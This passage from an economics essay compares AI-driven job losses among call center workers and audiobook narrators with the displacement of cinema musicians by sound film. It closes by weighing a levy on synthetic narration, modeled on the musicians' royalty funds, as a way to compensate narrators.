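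The effects of AI on cultural work are also hard to isolate. In a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) could not separate them from older trends and other economic forces.

Call centers look more like a trade in decline. Their worldwide employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and has since stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

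Even so, theater musicians lost about half their jobs in less time than it has taken call centers to lose 5 percent of theirs. Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call centers were still growing, and economists in the article gave a reason similar to the offset for audiobooks. Software that translates or otherwise reduces language barriers makes it easier to hire people in other countries, just as an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. This could help workers in poorer countries while reducing jobs in richer ones, but it won't help either group much if software eventually handles the calls by itself.

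### Which lessons carry over

The idea that incumbents bear the loss carries over only in part. Cinema owners dismissed whole orchestras, so the loss fell on people who had trained for years. So far employers exposed to AI seem mostly to have kept their staff and hired fewer beginners. Incumbents are in most danger when a machine takes over an entire job at once, or when they have to win each piece of work separately, as narrators do. Employers may hesitate to dismiss experienced workers, but narrators lack this protection because an author can choose software for the next book without dismissing anyone.

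Beginners who miss out on a job may also lose less than incumbents who are dismissed. After telephone companies removed operators' jobs, the next generation of young women generally found other work. The American payroll study cannot show whether young people are finding other work now, because it does not follow those whom employers didn't hire. But employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in its sample was only about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Growth in other occupations therefore offset most of the fall in exposed ones, though the people who missed out did not necessarily want those other jobs.

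The lesson that gains go to other people applies better to other work. Sound film led to promotions for projectionists' assistants and made a few hundred studio musicians richer. Few call center workers seem to reach the better jobs in neighboring occupations either. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of those who changed occupation in the middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Growth in a neighboring occupation is therefore weak evidence that displaced workers are all right.

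Contracts should also continue to affect timing, at least for employees. Washington's theaters had sound equipment for months or years before a new agreement let them dismiss their musicians. Permanent contracts may have a similar effect in France now, which would help explain why the change appeared in hiring before it appeared in total employment. So a small loss in the first few years is poor evidence that the eventual loss will be small. The delay is much shorter for narrators, because a typical contract covers a single book.

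The musicians' experience may be too optimistic a guide because AI could shrink several occupations at once, including those that displaced workers would normally enter. Sound film replaced musicians in cinemas but did not threaten jobs in offices, shops or most other places where they might look for work. The Depression separately threatened those jobs, and many musicians stayed unemployed. With AI, a former call center worker who moves into general office work may be entering another job that software can do. The studies of telephone operators and declining occupations mostly describe workers who could move into other occupations.

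AI also keeps improving, so in two years it may be able to do alone a job that it only assists with now. By 1931 it was clear which musicians a recorded score could replace. Nobody can say with much confidence which office workers AI will be able to replace, and the current lack of widespread job losses does not settle the question.

### A levy modeled on the musicians' funds

A levy on synthetic narration could pay people to record books, much as the record companies' royalties paid musicians to give free concerts. Its administrators would not need to identify the narrators who had lost work, a nearly impossible task. The main difficulty would be deciding what to charge for.

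A percentage of sales of synthetically narrated audiobooks would raise very little. These audiobooks earned American publishers about $730,000 in 2025, so the top rate in the 1948 record agreement, 2.5 percent, would have brought in about $18,000, enough for four or five ten-hour novels at $4,000 each.

A fixed charge on each finished hour could raise more in theory, since $20 an hour on 40,000 ten-hour books would come to $8 million. But the average synthetic title on Audible seems to have had only a couple of complete listens, so few authors would pay $200 to publish one. Most would go without an audiobook, and neither narrators nor listeners would gain anything.

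The AFM avoided this problem by charging for every record, including those that displaced nobody. Its first royalty on a 35-cent record was about 0.7 percent of the price. The same share of all American audiobook revenue would be about $17 million a year, enough for more than 4,000 ten-hour novels. But nearly all of this money would come from books narrated by people. Publishers might recover some of it by paying narrators less, and successful narrators could then complain, as the Los Angeles musicians did, that the fund was giving away their wages.

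Narrators would also need a way to get the levy imposed. A strike would have little effect on authors who use stock voices, but a legislature could require the levy by law. It should probably collect the levy from retailers, because only a few companies sell most audiobooks, while anyone can generate one at home or abroad. Television producers escaped the AFM's 5 percent charge by using foreign recordings, and a levy on software companies would encourage similar avoidance.

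The money would be best spent on recordings the market does not provide, such as books in languages with few audiobooks. An independent trustee could choose them and reserve some of the work for beginners, whose usual clients are the authors most likely to switch to software. This would be a reasonable way to support human narration but poor compensation, since an established narrator who had lost half her bookings might receive nothing.

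There is a separate case for paying people whose recordings train voice models, because they supplied something the developers used, whether or not they later lost work. Combining these payments with compensation for lost work would recreate the musicians' quarrel over whose money it was.

The model is harder to apply outside the arts. People still enjoyed live concerts when they owned records, so the musicians' fund paid for something of value. Nobody needs a call center worker to answer a question that software has already answered, and paying someone to do it would be like paying the standby orchestras of the 1920s. A fund for these workers would have to pay for training or replace part of their lost wages. General taxes and unemployment insurance can do that for anyone who loses a job, and no official has to decide whether AI, remote work or a recession was the cause.
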